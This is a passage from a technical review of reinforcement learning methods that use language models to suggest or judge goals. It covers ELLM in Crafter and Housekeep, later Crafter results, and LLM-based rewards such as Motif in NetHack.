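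In the Crafter experiments, matches usually had a similarity above 0.97, because the hand-written captions of transitions are action names, such as "attack skeleton", and the LLM's suggestions usually follow the same pattern. A correct match has a similarity of almost exactly 1, and the published settings use a threshold of 0.99. At that threshold, SentenceBERT does little more than check that the words are the same. Its tolerance for different wording matters only when the captions are less regular.

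*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) gives some support for a strict threshold. It reports that false positive rewards, which are given for something the agent did not achieve, harm learning more than missed rewards do. Its proposed remedy, which is close to ELLM's rule, is to reward the agent once, and only when the similarity is above a high threshold.

### Open questions and yes/no questions

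Du and colleagues tried two ways of getting goals from an LLM. In Crafter they used open-ended generation with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. The prompt lists eight verbs the agent can use, including "chop", "drink" and "place", but not the nouns. It then gives two sample scenes with suggested goals, the caption of the agent's own scene, and the question "What do you do?" Codex's reply becomes the list of goals.

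The sample scenes were included to show Codex the right format, but six of the seven goals in them were also among the ten good goals for which ELLM agents earned rewards. Some of the useful guidance therefore came from the people who wrote the prompt. In a preliminary check, a longer prompt with written rules and only two sample goals gave similar performance in pretraining, although a smaller share of Codex's suggestions were good.

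In Housekeep, ELLM uses the closed form with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. A program lists every combination of an object and a *receptacle* (a place that can hold it) and asks the model a yes/no question about each one. The prompt includes three solved examples, including that a dirty spoon does not belong on a chair and that a clean sock belongs in a drawer. ELLM accepts a combination when the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No". If ELLM accepts "vase on the living room table", the agent can earn one reward for picking up a vase that isn't in an accepted place and another for putting it on the table.

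The open form can produce goals that nobody listed beforehand, including impossible ones such as placing lava. The closed form is limited to a list of candidate goals, so it needs an environment where a program can enumerate them. Five objects and ten receptacles give only 50 questions, but enumerating every worthwhile goal in an open-ended game would be much harder.

The robot in Housekeep moves by low-level actions, such as stepping forward, turning and looking down. A goal like putting the vase on the table therefore takes many steps, while many Crafter goals take a single action once the agent is in the right place. ELLM rewards the agent only on the step that completes the goal, so the agent still has to find the earlier steps by trial and error.

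### Agents that know their goals and agents that don't

ELLM calculates the reward the same way whether or not the agent sees the suggested goals. In the goal-conditioned version, the policy $\pi(a \mid o, E(g_{1:k}))$ receives an embedding of the suggestions along with its observation. In the goal-free version, the policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ receives only the observation and has to learn what to do from its rewards.

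The goal-conditioned agent needs time to learn what the embeddings mean, but people can later direct it by giving it new goals. The goal-free agent has less to learn, but it cannot see which goals are still on the list. Du and colleagues suggest that it may infer them from the situation, since a nearby tree usually means that chopping it will earn a reward.

ELLM's goal-conditioned agent receives all the current suggestions at once, joined into a single text, and can pursue any of them, whereas the agent in the two-room grid pursued one goal per episode. The encoder, Sentence Transformers' *paraphrase-MiniLM-L3-v2*, turns the whole text into one embedding, which has 384 numbers according to the model card. Adding or removing one goal therefore changes the embedding of the entire list.

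In the main experiments, both versions of the agent received an embedding of the scene caption along with the image, because this improved performance. These ELLM agents therefore need captions for as long as they run, unlike Tam and colleagues' agents.

### Who proposes, who describes and who scores

The phrase "rewards from a language model" can suggest that an LLM watches the agent and judges it. In ELLM, several separate components do the work:

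| Job | Crafter | Housekeep |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the scene | Hand-written code | Hand-written code |
| Propose goals | Codex, by writing them | text-davinci-002, by answering yes or no |
| Drop goals already reached | Hand-written code | Hand-written code |
| Describe the transition | Hand-written code or a trained captioner | Hand-written code |
| Score the match | SentenceBERT | SentenceBERT |

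The LLM that generates the goals gets no feedback on whether the agent met them. Each prompt describes only the present scene, and training the agent does not change the LLM. If the LLM suggests placing lava, it can suggest the same thing in the next identical scene, whatever happened in the game.

Such impossible suggestions do little harm, because the agent can never earn a reward for them. Missing suggestions are more serious. Codex's suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs for mining stone, so ELLM never rewarded making one. Du and colleagues suggest telling the LLM what the agent has achieved so far, or adding a novelty bonus such as RND so the agent also explores beyond the suggestions.

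In the scoring step, SentenceBERT compares two texts and has no access to the game, so the reward can only be as accurate as the caption. Crafter's hand-written code reads the scene directly from the simulator, but it counts an action as successful if the agent tries it in front of the right object, without checking every prerequisite. An agent can therefore earn a reward for trying to mine stone without a pickaxe.

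Outside a simulator, a program usually cannot look up what is in the scene. To see how ELLM would cope, Du and colleagues trained a captioner for transitions in Crafter on 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. It works in three stages:

1. CLIP, the image encoder that Tam and colleagues also used, embeds the images from before and after the action.
2. A small trained network combines these embeddings with the changes in the agent's inventory and in the objects around it.
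3. GPT-2, an older text generator, turns the result into a sentence such as "You built a sword out of wood."

These sentences differ more from the LLM's goals than action names do, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5. On average, the reward missed 11% of real achievements. It missed every instance of chopping grass, because people had described the result (collecting a sapling) rather than the action.

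False matches were also common, especially between achievements that shared a word. When the agent chopped a tree, its caption was also likely to match "chop grass". This could weaken the protection against repetition, since an agent already rewarded for chopping a tree might chop another and collect the reward for grass. ELLM still performed fairly well with this captioner, but the test relied partly on the simulator. ELLM used the learned captions only for transitions where the action had succeeded, and the captioner received the changes in inventory and nearby objects as data.

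In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured how often sentence matching goes wrong in a more recent system that uses the same rule. They trained agents to operate Android phones, using SentenceBERT and a similarity threshold to match descriptions of each action with intermediate steps such as clicking the search button. On 500 pairs labelled by people, about half of them true matches, SentenceBERT was right 81.3% of the time at the best threshold, 0.75. GPT-4o, judging the same pairs, was right 85.4% of the time.

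The small encoder was almost as accurate as GPT-4o, a much larger model, and took 11 seconds instead of 780. An error rate of nearly one in five is still high for a reward. Zheng and colleagues reduce the risk by fixing the order of the steps and comparing each action only with the next step. ELLM doesn't order its goals, and compares each caption with every goal on its list.

Researchers can skip the sentence matching when a simulator can detect success exactly. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents in Craftax, a successor to Crafter, that train on one goal per episode from a supplied list. The policy receives the goal through a frozen text encoder, as in goal-conditioned ELLM, but the reward is 1 on the step where the goal succeeds and 0 otherwise, even for a near match.

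### The cost of asking at every step

Each query took 0.02 seconds, so querying at every step of a 5-million-step run would take more than 27 hours. Du and colleagues trained their agents at roughly 100,000 steps an hour, so a run that long already took about 50 hours, and the queries would have lengthened it by more than half. OpenAI's rate limits would have lengthened it much more.

Cost was also a problem. Codex was free, but text-davinci-002 cost 2 cents per 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). If each prompt were 100 tokens long, 5 million queries would cost $10,000. The smaller GPT-3 models were cheaper, but they had given worse results in early experiments.

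The solution was *caching*, which means storing each answer and reusing it whenever the same prompt recurs. This works well for ELLM because its captions leave out detail. Crafter's scene caption names each kind of object once, regardless of number or position, so many different images produce the same prompt. ELLM also filters finished goals out of the LLM's answer rather than changing the prompt, so the agent's history doesn't create new prompts. In Housekeep, each combination of object and receptacle needs only one query. The researchers also shared the cache between runs, and by the end of the project a run made almost no new queries.

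Telling the LLM about past achievements, as proposed, would make caching less effective, because the same scene would produce different prompts depending on what the agent had already achieved. Caching also preserves mistakes. If the stored answer for a scene leaves out a useful goal, that goal will be missing on every later visit to the scene.

The cache may now matter for reproducing the work. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates for both Codex and text-davinci-002, the last in January 2024, so nobody can repeat the original experiments with the same models without the stored answers.

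Caching helps much less when captions rarely repeat. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, judged the original ELLM impractical for NetHack, where training takes billions of steps. Other researchers have changed how often they use the LLM or which one they use. *SCOPE* (2025) uses an LLM only once, before training its agent on a text-based crafting game. In Crafter, *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that researchers can run on their own computers without paying for each query. Cost still limits methods that work from images. *GoalLadder* (2025) cites the price of vision-language models as the reason for not testing in more environments.

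### Safeguards against harmful goals

An LLM that suggests goals can also suggest bad ones. Du and colleagues warn that language models absorb social biases and stereotypes from their training text, and that an agent rewarded for following their suggestions could learn to act on them. This hardly matters in a game about chopping trees, but it could in a robot that works among people. They propose three safeguards, which can be combined:

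- Filter the LLM's suggestions for harmful content before they become goals.
- Put guidelines in the prompt about what kinds of goals to suggest.
- Use only the closed form, with a carefully restricted list of possible goals.

The ELLM experiments did not test any of these safeguards. The closed list gives the firmest control because the agent can only receive goals that are on it. But someone has to define the list, and ELLM was meant to reduce that kind of work. Filters and guidelines keep the open form's flexibility, but depend on recognising a harmful goal from its wording. All three safeguards apply to the goals and not to how the agent reaches them. A robot with the harmless goal of putting a vase on a table could still knock over a lamp on the way, and ELLM's reward would not reflect this.

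Restricted goals have since become common for practical reasons. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers often limit an LLM's goals to a set of valid instructions that the agent can carry out. *GoalLadder* repeats the concern about bias and advises against using such systems around people until researchers have studied the problem thoroughly.

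## What ELLM gained in Crafter and Housekeep

Du and colleagues tested whether an agent rewarded only for suggested goals learns useful behaviour, and whether what it learns helps with later tasks. In Crafter, ELLM agents unlocked at least twice as many achievements as agents that explored for novelty alone. The benefit for later tasks was much less consistent.

### Crafter and its 260 actions

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) presented Crafter as a fast way to test many abilities in a single game. Each episode takes place on a new map of 64 by 64 squares, with forests, lakes, caves and lava. The agent sees only four squares to each side and three above and below. It must eat, drink and sleep to stay alive, and more zombies appear at night.

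Crafter has 22 achievements, including collecting wood, defeating a zombie and mining a diamond. It gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent unlocks each one in an episode, adds 0.1 for every health point the agent regains, and subtracts 0.1 for every point it loses. Many achievements depend on earlier ones. To mine a diamond, the agent needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. Building the furnace takes stone, which the agent can mine only with a wooden pickaxe that it makes at a table.

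Hafner's score for comparing agents gives extra weight to rare achievements. If $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement $i$, the score is

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

Finding diamonds in 1% of episodes instead of none raises $1+S$ by 3.2%, while collecting wood in 95% of episodes instead of 90% raises it by 0.24%.

Hafner also set up a version of the test without the game's reward, so agents have to rely on intrinsic rewards. Rewarding novelty hardly helped, as an RND agent scored 2.0% after a million steps, compared with 1.6% for random actions and 50.5% for human experts.

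Du and colleagues' version of Crafter has 260 actions, which makes exploration harder still. Each action combines one of 13 verbs, including the four directions of movement, with one of 19 nouns or no noun, and most of the pairs are nonsense. With the original 17 actions, common sense would help less and ELLM's lead would probably be smaller.

Two other changes made the game easier for every method. The agent did more damage to enemies, and a crafting table required one piece of wood instead of two. In three runs per method without these changes, the results differed only slightly and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

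### Six achievements without the game's reward

During pretraining, the agents received no reward from the game. Du and colleagues trained five agents with each method, using different random seeds, and counted how many different achievements the agents unlocked per episode.

| Method | What earns a reward | Achievements per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Any sensible goal that is feasible at the moment, from a hand-written list | About 9 |
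| ELLM | Any goal that Codex suggests | About 6 |
| Novelty | Any verb and noun in front of the right object, including "drink tree" | Fewer than 3 |
| APT | Observations far from their nearest neighbours in a sample of past ones | Fewer than 3 |
| RND | Observations that a trained network predicts badly | Fewer than 3 |

NovelD, the bonus that Mu and colleagues had extended with language, did about as well as the other novelty methods. The policies trained with the other methods also received the scene caption, which helped all of them, so captions alone cannot explain ELLM's lead. Showing the ELLM agent its list of goals made no clear difference at this stage.

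The most useful comparison is between the oracle and the novelty baseline. Both use hand-written code to check whether the agent has reached a goal, and both reward each goal once per episode. The main difference is that the novelty baseline also rewards nonsensical goals. It reached fewer than 3 achievements, while the oracle reached about 9, and this gap roughly measures how much it helps to know which goals make sense. ELLM closed somewhat more than half of the gap without a hand-written list of sensible goals.

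Even the oracle agents missed 13 of the 22 achievements. Their goals were sensible and feasible by design, so much of the shortfall must come from the learning algorithm or the length of training. All the agents used DQN, an algorithm from 2013 that estimates the return of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. A stronger learner might have achieved more with the same suggestions.

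### Pointless goals did little harm

Du and colleagues sorted both Codex's suggestions and the goals that earned rewards into four groups. They repeated this for the longer prompt, which replaces most of the sample goals with written rules.

| Kind of goal | Example | Suggested, main prompt | Rewarded, main prompt | Suggested, two sample goals | Rewarded, two sample goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
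| Good | Chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Against common sense | Attack plant | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Not feasible at the moment | Make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Impossible in the game | Place lava | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

With the main prompt, nearly two-thirds of the suggestions were good. But 32.4% of the rewarded goals defied common sense, about twice the share of such goals among the suggestions. Part of this increase occurs because goals that the agent cannot reach are never rewarded. But if the agent had reached good and senseless goals equally often, only about 20% of the rewarded goals would have been senseless. The agent probably reached senseless goals more often because they are easy. To "attack" a plant, it only has to stand in front of one and choose that action, while placing a table requires wood.

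The main prompt included sample goals, so it is unclear how much Codex contributed. Codex suggested 51 different actions, of which 15 were good, and agents earned rewards for 10 of the good ones. Six of those 10 were already in the prompt, so Codex itself came up with only four useful goals that agents reached.

The similar performance with the longer prompt removes much of this doubt. People still supplied some guidance, though, by writing rules in that prompt for Codex to use its knowledge of Minecraft and avoid goals like "Eat skeleton".

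Surprisingly, exploration held up when the share of good suggestions fell by almost half. This is probably because a senseless goal does the agent very little harm, as the agent is rewarded for it at most once per episode, often for a single action. The once-per-episode rule is essential but not enough on its own, because the novelty baseline had it too and its agents still unlocked fewer than three achievements.

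### The missing pickaxe and the learned captioner

When Codex failed to suggest making a wooden pickaxe, it could hold the agent back far more than a bad suggestion would. At least nine of the 22 achievements, including the pickaxe itself, were then out of reach unless the agent made one by chance.

The gap also shows the limit of general knowledge. Anyone who has played Minecraft knows that the wooden pickaxe comes first, but nothing in a caption such as "You see tree and stone" indicates this. One solution is to give the language model the rules. In *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, a language model reads Hafner's paper and part of the game's code before training and produces a graph of sub-goals and their prerequisites, such as wood and a table for a wooden sword. A second model criticises the plans that the first proposes, and a third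 revises them where necessary. This makes gaps less likely, but it requires an environment with written rules and relies less on common sense.

Another weakness was that the learned captioner's errors led to both missed and undeserved rewards. Du and colleagues measured these errors on only 27 to 100 examples of each achievement, so the error rates for individual achievements are rough estimates.

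They then pretrained agents with these captions, in three runs per method. ELLM's performance fell more than that of the other methods but remained fairly good. This fits the results with the longer prompt, since an undeserved reward does limited damage when the agent can collect it only once per episode. The test was also mild because, with the simulator's help, the captioner could confuse two achievements but could not turn a failed action into a reward. Later studies found more serious harm from false positive rewards.

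### Seven tasks after pretraining

Du and colleagues next gave the agents seven tasks in Crafter, each with its own extrinsic reward. Placing a crafting table and attacking a cow were easy, because most agents had often done both in pretraining. To make a wooden sword, the agent must chop a tree, build a table, chop another tree and craft the sword at the table. To mine stone, it must make a pickaxe in a similar way and then find stone. Every method failed at mining stone when only the last step was rewarded, so the researchers also rewarded the earlier steps.

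The other three tasks combined familiar actions in new ways. One was to chop four trees one after another, which ELLM's once-per-episode rule had discouraged. Another was to collect water and then chop grass. The last was to place two plants in a row, which no suggested goal could have described exactly because the captions could not express a row.

*Fine-tuning* a pretrained agent means continuing to train the same network on the new task. In Crafter, this worked poorly for every method, including the oracle. Early in fine-tuning, agents often unlearned everything useful, even how to move around to interact with objects.

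Du and colleagues think the change in rewards was the cause. In pretraining, the agent had learned to expect frequent rewards from its usual actions. On the new task, the same actions earned almost nothing, so the algorithm lowered its estimates of their value and the agent stopped choosing them. They tried lowering the learning rate, freezing early layers, rescaling rewards and reducing random exploration at the start. These measures helped somewhat, but the agents either learned more slowly than agents trained from scratch or ended up performing worse.

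The pretrained agents were more useful as guides. A new agent learns the task from scratch with *ε-greedy exploration*, which means it takes an exploratory action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. The pretrained policy chooses half of the exploratory actions, which would normally all be random. With ε at 0.2, for example, the new agent would follow its own estimates on 80% of steps, follow the pretrained policy on 10%, and act randomly on the remaining 10%. Because the new agent doesn't inherit the old estimates of reward, it doesn't have to unlearn them.

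With this kind of guidance, ELLM was the only method to score above zero on all seven tasks. RND and APT, the strongest baselines, each failed completely on at least one. The goal-conditioned version of ELLM did best on average, but it received the sequence of sub-goals for each task. The goal-free version is therefore the fairer comparison with RND and APT, and it also scored above zero on every task.

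Results varied widely between tasks and, for some tasks, between runs. ELLM agents had typically learned to place tables and attack cows in pretraining, so different runs gave similar results on those tasks. They had typically not learned to make wooden swords, so success there depended on how soon each new agent happened to make one. With five runs per task, scores above zero show only that ELLM's guidance led to some success on every task, not that agents solved the harder ones reliably.

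### Tidying four rooms in Housekeep

Housekeep tests whether suggested goals also help when each one takes many small movements.

In the original *Housekeep* benchmark (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022), a robot has to tidy a home without being told where things belong. To define "tidy", the researchers asked 372 people to sort a room's surfaces into three groups for a given object: where it would be after tidying, where it might be before tidying, and where it would never be. Ten people judged each object-room pair, and a placement counts as correct if more than half of them put it in the first group.

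People often disagreed about where objects belong. Kant and colleagues kept the eight most consistent answers out of each ten, and still found only fair to moderate agreement for about 90% of the data. Agreement was higher for tools and stationery than for fruit, medicines and packaged food, which different households keep in different places. When a language model's placement of such an object is marked wrong, it may reflect a different preference rather than an error.

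The full Housekeep benchmark has 1,799 objects and 14 homes, averaging 7.5 rooms each. Kant and colleagues used a language model to plan where objects should go, and separate components to explore and navigate. Their robot placed 30% of objects correctly when it had seen those kinds of object in training, and 23% when it had not.

Du and colleagues used a much smaller version of Housekeep because their agent had to learn everything by reinforcement learning, including how to move. This version has four scenes, each with one room and five misplaced objects. They chose this setting because sensible goals are especially valuable in it, so it favours ELLM, as the modified Crafter does.

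They first checked how well the language model, text-davinci-002, judged placements:

| Room | Misplaced objects | Correct placements accepted | Wrong placements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peppermint, lamp, lantern, herring fillets, vase | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| 2 | Lamp, sparkling water, plant, candle holder, mustard bottle | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| 3 | Pack of cola cans, electric heater, helmet, golf ball, fruit snack | 50% | 94.0% |
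| 4 | Chocolate, ramekin, pan, shredder, knife | 66.7% | 87.6% |

The model was better at rejecting wrong placements than at recognising correct ones. But wrong placements are far more numerous, so even a low error rate adds many wrong goals. Suppose a room has 60 possible placements, 6 of them correct. With the accuracy measured in room 3, the model would accept 3 of the correct placements and about 3 of the 54 wrong ones, so about half of the robot's goals would be wrong. The robot would also never be rewarded for the other 3 correct placements.

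Some of the errors are debatable. The model accepted a vase on the living room table and rejected a pan in the living room cabinet. Both answers contradict the benchmark, but many people would give them too.

Pretraining lasted 4 million steps. In three of the four rooms, ELLM agents placed more objects correctly than agents using RND, APT or plain novelty. Their success rates were much higher in rooms 1 and 2, where the model had correctly identified most of the right placements. This suggests the gain came from the model's knowledge, although four rooms are too few to establish the pattern firmly.

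The comparison with the novelty baseline supports the same explanation. That baseline rewarded the agent for every new instance of picking up or placing something, wherever the object ended up, so ELLM's lead can't be due only to rewards for handling objects.

Accuracy seems to relate to performance differently in Housekeep than in Crafter, where agents did as well with a much lower share of good suggestions. This is probably because the longer prompt in Crafter mostly added bad goals, while each room in Housekeep has only a few correct placements, and every one that the model rejects removes a reward for part of the actual task.

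In Housekeep, ELLM agents matched or beat the others after another million steps of fine-tuning with rewards for correct placements. The goals the model suggested were close enough to the real task that the agents had little to unlearn. The goal-conditioned version still got worse at first, presumably because changing any one goal changed the embedding of the entire list.

Du and colleagues also tried the pretrained agents as guides in Housekeep. ELLM again matched or beat the baselines, but RND and APT came closer to it than they had with fine-tuning. A guide only has to lead the new agent to useful situations now and then, so it can help even if its training had little to do with the task.

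### The same goals with a stronger learner

ELLM did badly when other researchers tested it in harder environments. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) introduced a competing method, DLLM, and ran ELLM's official code with goals from the same prompting procedure. ELLM failed in HomeGrid, a small simulated home where the agent receives its task as text. In Minecraft, agents earned a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond. After 100 million steps, ELLM averaged 0.3 and DLLM averaged 10.0. Two methods without a language model also scored higher than ELLM, with DreamerV3 at 9.1 and PPO, a standard learning algorithm, at 4.1.

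Since ELLM and DLLM obtained their goals the same way, most of the difference must come from how the agents learned. DLLM builds on DreamerV3, which learns to predict how the environment will respond and then trains the policy largely on imagined experience. DLLM gives intrinsic rewards within this imagined experience and uses RND to reduce the reward for a goal as the goal becomes familiar. ELLM's 0.3 is therefore weak evidence of how valuable suggested goals are.

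The Crafter results in the same paper give a better idea of that value. These agents also received the game's reward, and trained for a million steps:

| Method | Use of language | Crafter score | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | None | 14.5% | 11.7 |
| Dynalang | Reads text, including the suggested goals | 16.4% | 11.5 |
| DLLM with GPT-4 | Reads text and earns rewards for suggested goals | 26.4% | 12.4 |

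Rewarding the agent for the suggested goals raised the score considerably, but showing it the goals made little difference. The game reward hardly changed, which means the suggestions helped mainly with rare achievements, such as making stone tools and collecting iron. The three methods also differ in other ways, so the goals may not account for all of the improvement.

### Crafter in 2025 and 2026

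Agents that receive the game's reward no longer need a language model to do well in Crafter. Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, reported the first agent to beat the human experts' score within 10 million steps. The agent scored 58.1%, compared with the experts' 50.5%, and unlocked each of the 22 achievements at least once during evaluation.

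With less training, whether an agent beats human experts depends on the measure. In *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter. After a million steps, the agent earned 72.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 65.0% for human experts. But its score was lower than theirs (35.6% against 50.5%) because it did less well on the rarer achievements.

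Even an ordinary algorithm does well with much longer training. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained a standard PPO agent for 10 billion steps. It unlocked almost every achievement in each episode, but collected a diamond in only 35.0% of them. In 69.0% of episodes, it ended the game by walking into lava, apparently because it expected to lose more reward from failing health than it could still gain. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds significantly more often.

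Researchers now use Crafter mainly as a quick check before larger experiments. *CrafterDojo* (2025) compares it to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used for first tests of image recognition.

Crafter remains difficult for agents trained without the game's reward, as ELLM's were during pretraining. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to seek situations from which they could bring about many different outcomes, such as having wood and a table. After a billion steps, these agents unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic rewards. The method used no language model, but the researchers chose to measure outcomes by the contents of the agent's inventory. The result is not directly comparable with ELLM's 6 achievements, because ELLM's agents trained for only a few million steps, learned from images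 and captions, and had to choose among 260 actions. Ji and colleagues' agents used the original 17 actions and received an exact symbolic description of the visible scene.

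## Late 2023 to 2025: the language model as judge of events in NetHack

In ELLM, the language model suggests goals before the agent acts and receives no feedback on the results. Other researchers let the agent act first and then asked a language model whether the result was good. Judging an outcome is often easier than thinking of it beforehand. For example, a model that fails to suggest making a wooden pickaxe may still rate it as progress once the agent has made one.

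### Judging whole episodes and single actions

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used the same version of GPT-3 that ELLM used in Housekeep. At the end of an episode, the model receives a description of the task, the user's aim, a text account of what the agent did, and a question about whether this met the aim. "Yes" gives a reward of 1 and "no" gives 0. This reward replaces the extrinsic reward, because the purpose was to train agents to meet aims that are hard to write as a formula, such as negotiating in a "versatile" way.

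In the longest task, an agent bargained with a partner over books, hats and balls. For each of four negotiating styles, GPT-3's prompt included three example negotiations, each labelled yes or no for whether it showed that style, with a short explanation. GPT-3's own labels were right 90% of the time on average. The trained agents showed the right style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on exact definitions of the styles and 33% for agents trained with a small classifier that had learned from the same three examples without the explanations.

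The accuracy of the labels did not always predict how well an agent would learn. In a set of simple two-player games, only 61% of GPT-3's labels were correct, but 88% of the agents' choices were, because an agent needs to find only one acceptable outcome. For the versatile negotiation style, the small classifier was about as accurate as GPT-3 but gave the agent little to learn from. It rejected 96% of negotiations, which made it accurate because most were not versatile, but meant that the agent almost never received a reward.

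Triantafyllidis, Christianos and Li (2023), in *Intrinsic Language-Guided Exploration for Complex Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, asked for a judgement at every step. In their method, IGE-LLMs, GPT-4 reads a description of the current state and rates each available action from 0 to 1. The agent's total reward is

$$r = r^e + \lambda\, w\, r^i$$

where $r^i$ is the rating of the chosen action, $\lambda$ is a fixed scale and $w$ is a weight that shrinks during training. Early on, the ratings guide exploration. Later, the extrinsic reward dominates, so a wrong rating has less influence on what the agent finally does.

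They first tested IGE-LLMs on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves either straight down or diagonally at each step. Only an unbroken diagonal leads to the goal, so on a 64 by 64 grid a random agent would succeed once in $2^{63}$ attempts. IGE-LLMs did well even at 192 by 192, while RND performed worse as the grid grew.

The second test was a simulated laboratory, where a robot had to fetch a vial, put it in a rack and move the rack onto a conveyor belt. The agent chose among seven skills the robot had already learned, and the only extrinsic reward came at the end. IGE-LLMs clearly outperformed RND, visit counts and a curiosity bonus. It also clearly outperformed using GPT-4 to choose the skills directly.

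GPT-4 rated each new combination of state and action once, and a dictionary stored the rating. This works when a few binary facts about the objects in a room describe the whole situation. It would not work in a game with billions of steps and a huge variety of situations, where a limited number of judgements must cover everything the agent sees.

### Why researchers chose NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game in which the player must descend through more than 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and bring it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and a player whose character dies must start over. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), people often need years to win for the first time, even with the NetHack wiki. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a winning human game takes 10,000 to 100,000 turns.

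NetHack is practical for research on rewards because it runs fast enough for billions of training steps, and about 10 to 20% of its screens include a message describing an event, such as "You find a hidden door." Some language models have also learned about the game from their training text. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, correctly described the game's history and aim, while an older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, misidentified it as a first-person shooter.

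Most of the studies below use tasks from the NetHack Learning Environment, which connects the game to reinforcement learning software:

- **Score.** The agent earns the game's own points, which come fairly often, for example for killing monsters, collecting gold and reaching new levels.
- **Staircase.** The agent earns a single reward for reaching a certain level, such as the third or fourth.
- **Oracle.** The agent earns a single reward for finding a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between levels 5 and 9.

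### How Motif turns preferences into a reward

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, ask the language model to compare messages in advance and then train a reward model to imitate its choices. The method has four steps:

1. Collect observations from agents playing the game, and form 500,000 pairs.
2. Show the messages from each pair to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and ask which one suggests more progress. The answer can be the first, the second or neither.
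3. Train a small network to give each message a score that agrees with these choices.
4. Train a new agent with the scores as its intrinsic reward, with or without the extrinsic reward.

Llama 2 receives only the two messages, without the map, the character's health or the available actions, so its choice reflects whether an event is usually good, regardless of the current situation. The prompt begins with instructions to recall knowledge about NetHack and analyse both messages. The default version also includes a hint to prefer agents that raise their score by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs.

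The third step uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. If messages $a$ and $b$ have scores $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, the predicted probability that Llama 2 prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Suppose "The door opens." has a score of 1.2 and "It's solid stone." has a score of 0.2. Then

$$P = \frac{e^{1.2}}{e^{1.2} + e^{0.2}} = \frac{3.32}{3.32 + 1.22} \approx 0.73$$

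Training penalises the network by $-\log P$ of the choice Llama 2 made. The penalty is 0.31 if Llama 2 chose the door and 1.31 if it chose the stone. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order. An answer of "neither" counts as half a choice for each, so the penalty is smallest when the scores are equal.

Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would also give 0.73, so the comparisons alone don't fix how large the rewards should be. Klissarov and colleagues therefore rescale the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then make two more changes:

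$$r^i(m) = \begin{cases} r(m)/N(m)^3 & \text{if } r(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ is the median score, so a message in the lower half earns no reward. This removes much of the noise in Llama 2's choices, but it also discards information about bad events. The lowest-scoring messages included ones about kicking a kitten and kicking a little dog, and the threshold removes any penalty for doing either.

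$N(m)$ is the number of times message $m$ has appeared in the current episode. If this count includes the current appearance, a message with a rescaled score of 1.2 gives a reward of 1.2 the first time, 0.15 the second time and 0.04 the third. The total would stay below 1.45 however often the message appeared. ELLM is stricter, rewarding each goal only once per episode.

When the researchers removed the division, the method failed because the agents pursued items such as armour and weapons in endless loops. Llama 2 favoured messages about these items, which are useful to a human player, but the agents in this task had no action for using them.

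The highest-scoring messages included those about opening a door, moving a boulder, finding a hidden passage and killing a cave spider. Most of these are sensible, but "It's a wall." was also near the top, and longer messages tended to score higher.

### What Motif gained

On the score task, agents trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward collected more points than agents trained only on the game score. Agents trained on both rewards scored higher still. RND and two newer novelty bonuses gave no significant improvement over training on the game score alone.

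Klissarov and colleagues think part of the explanation is that Motif's reward comes early. A novelty bonus comes only after the agent has found something new, and the agent then has to work out which earlier action led there. Motif already rewards the agent for opening the door that leads there. This makes its reward similar to a potential function in reward shaping, but Motif doesn't subtract the reward when the agent leaves the situation, so the best policy may change.

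Agents trained on the score descended quickly, because new levels bring points and gold, and met monsters that they were too weak to fight. Those trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and survived longer. They killed their pet in about 33% of episodes, with wide variation between runs, while agents trained on the score did so in over 99%, since the game awards points for it.

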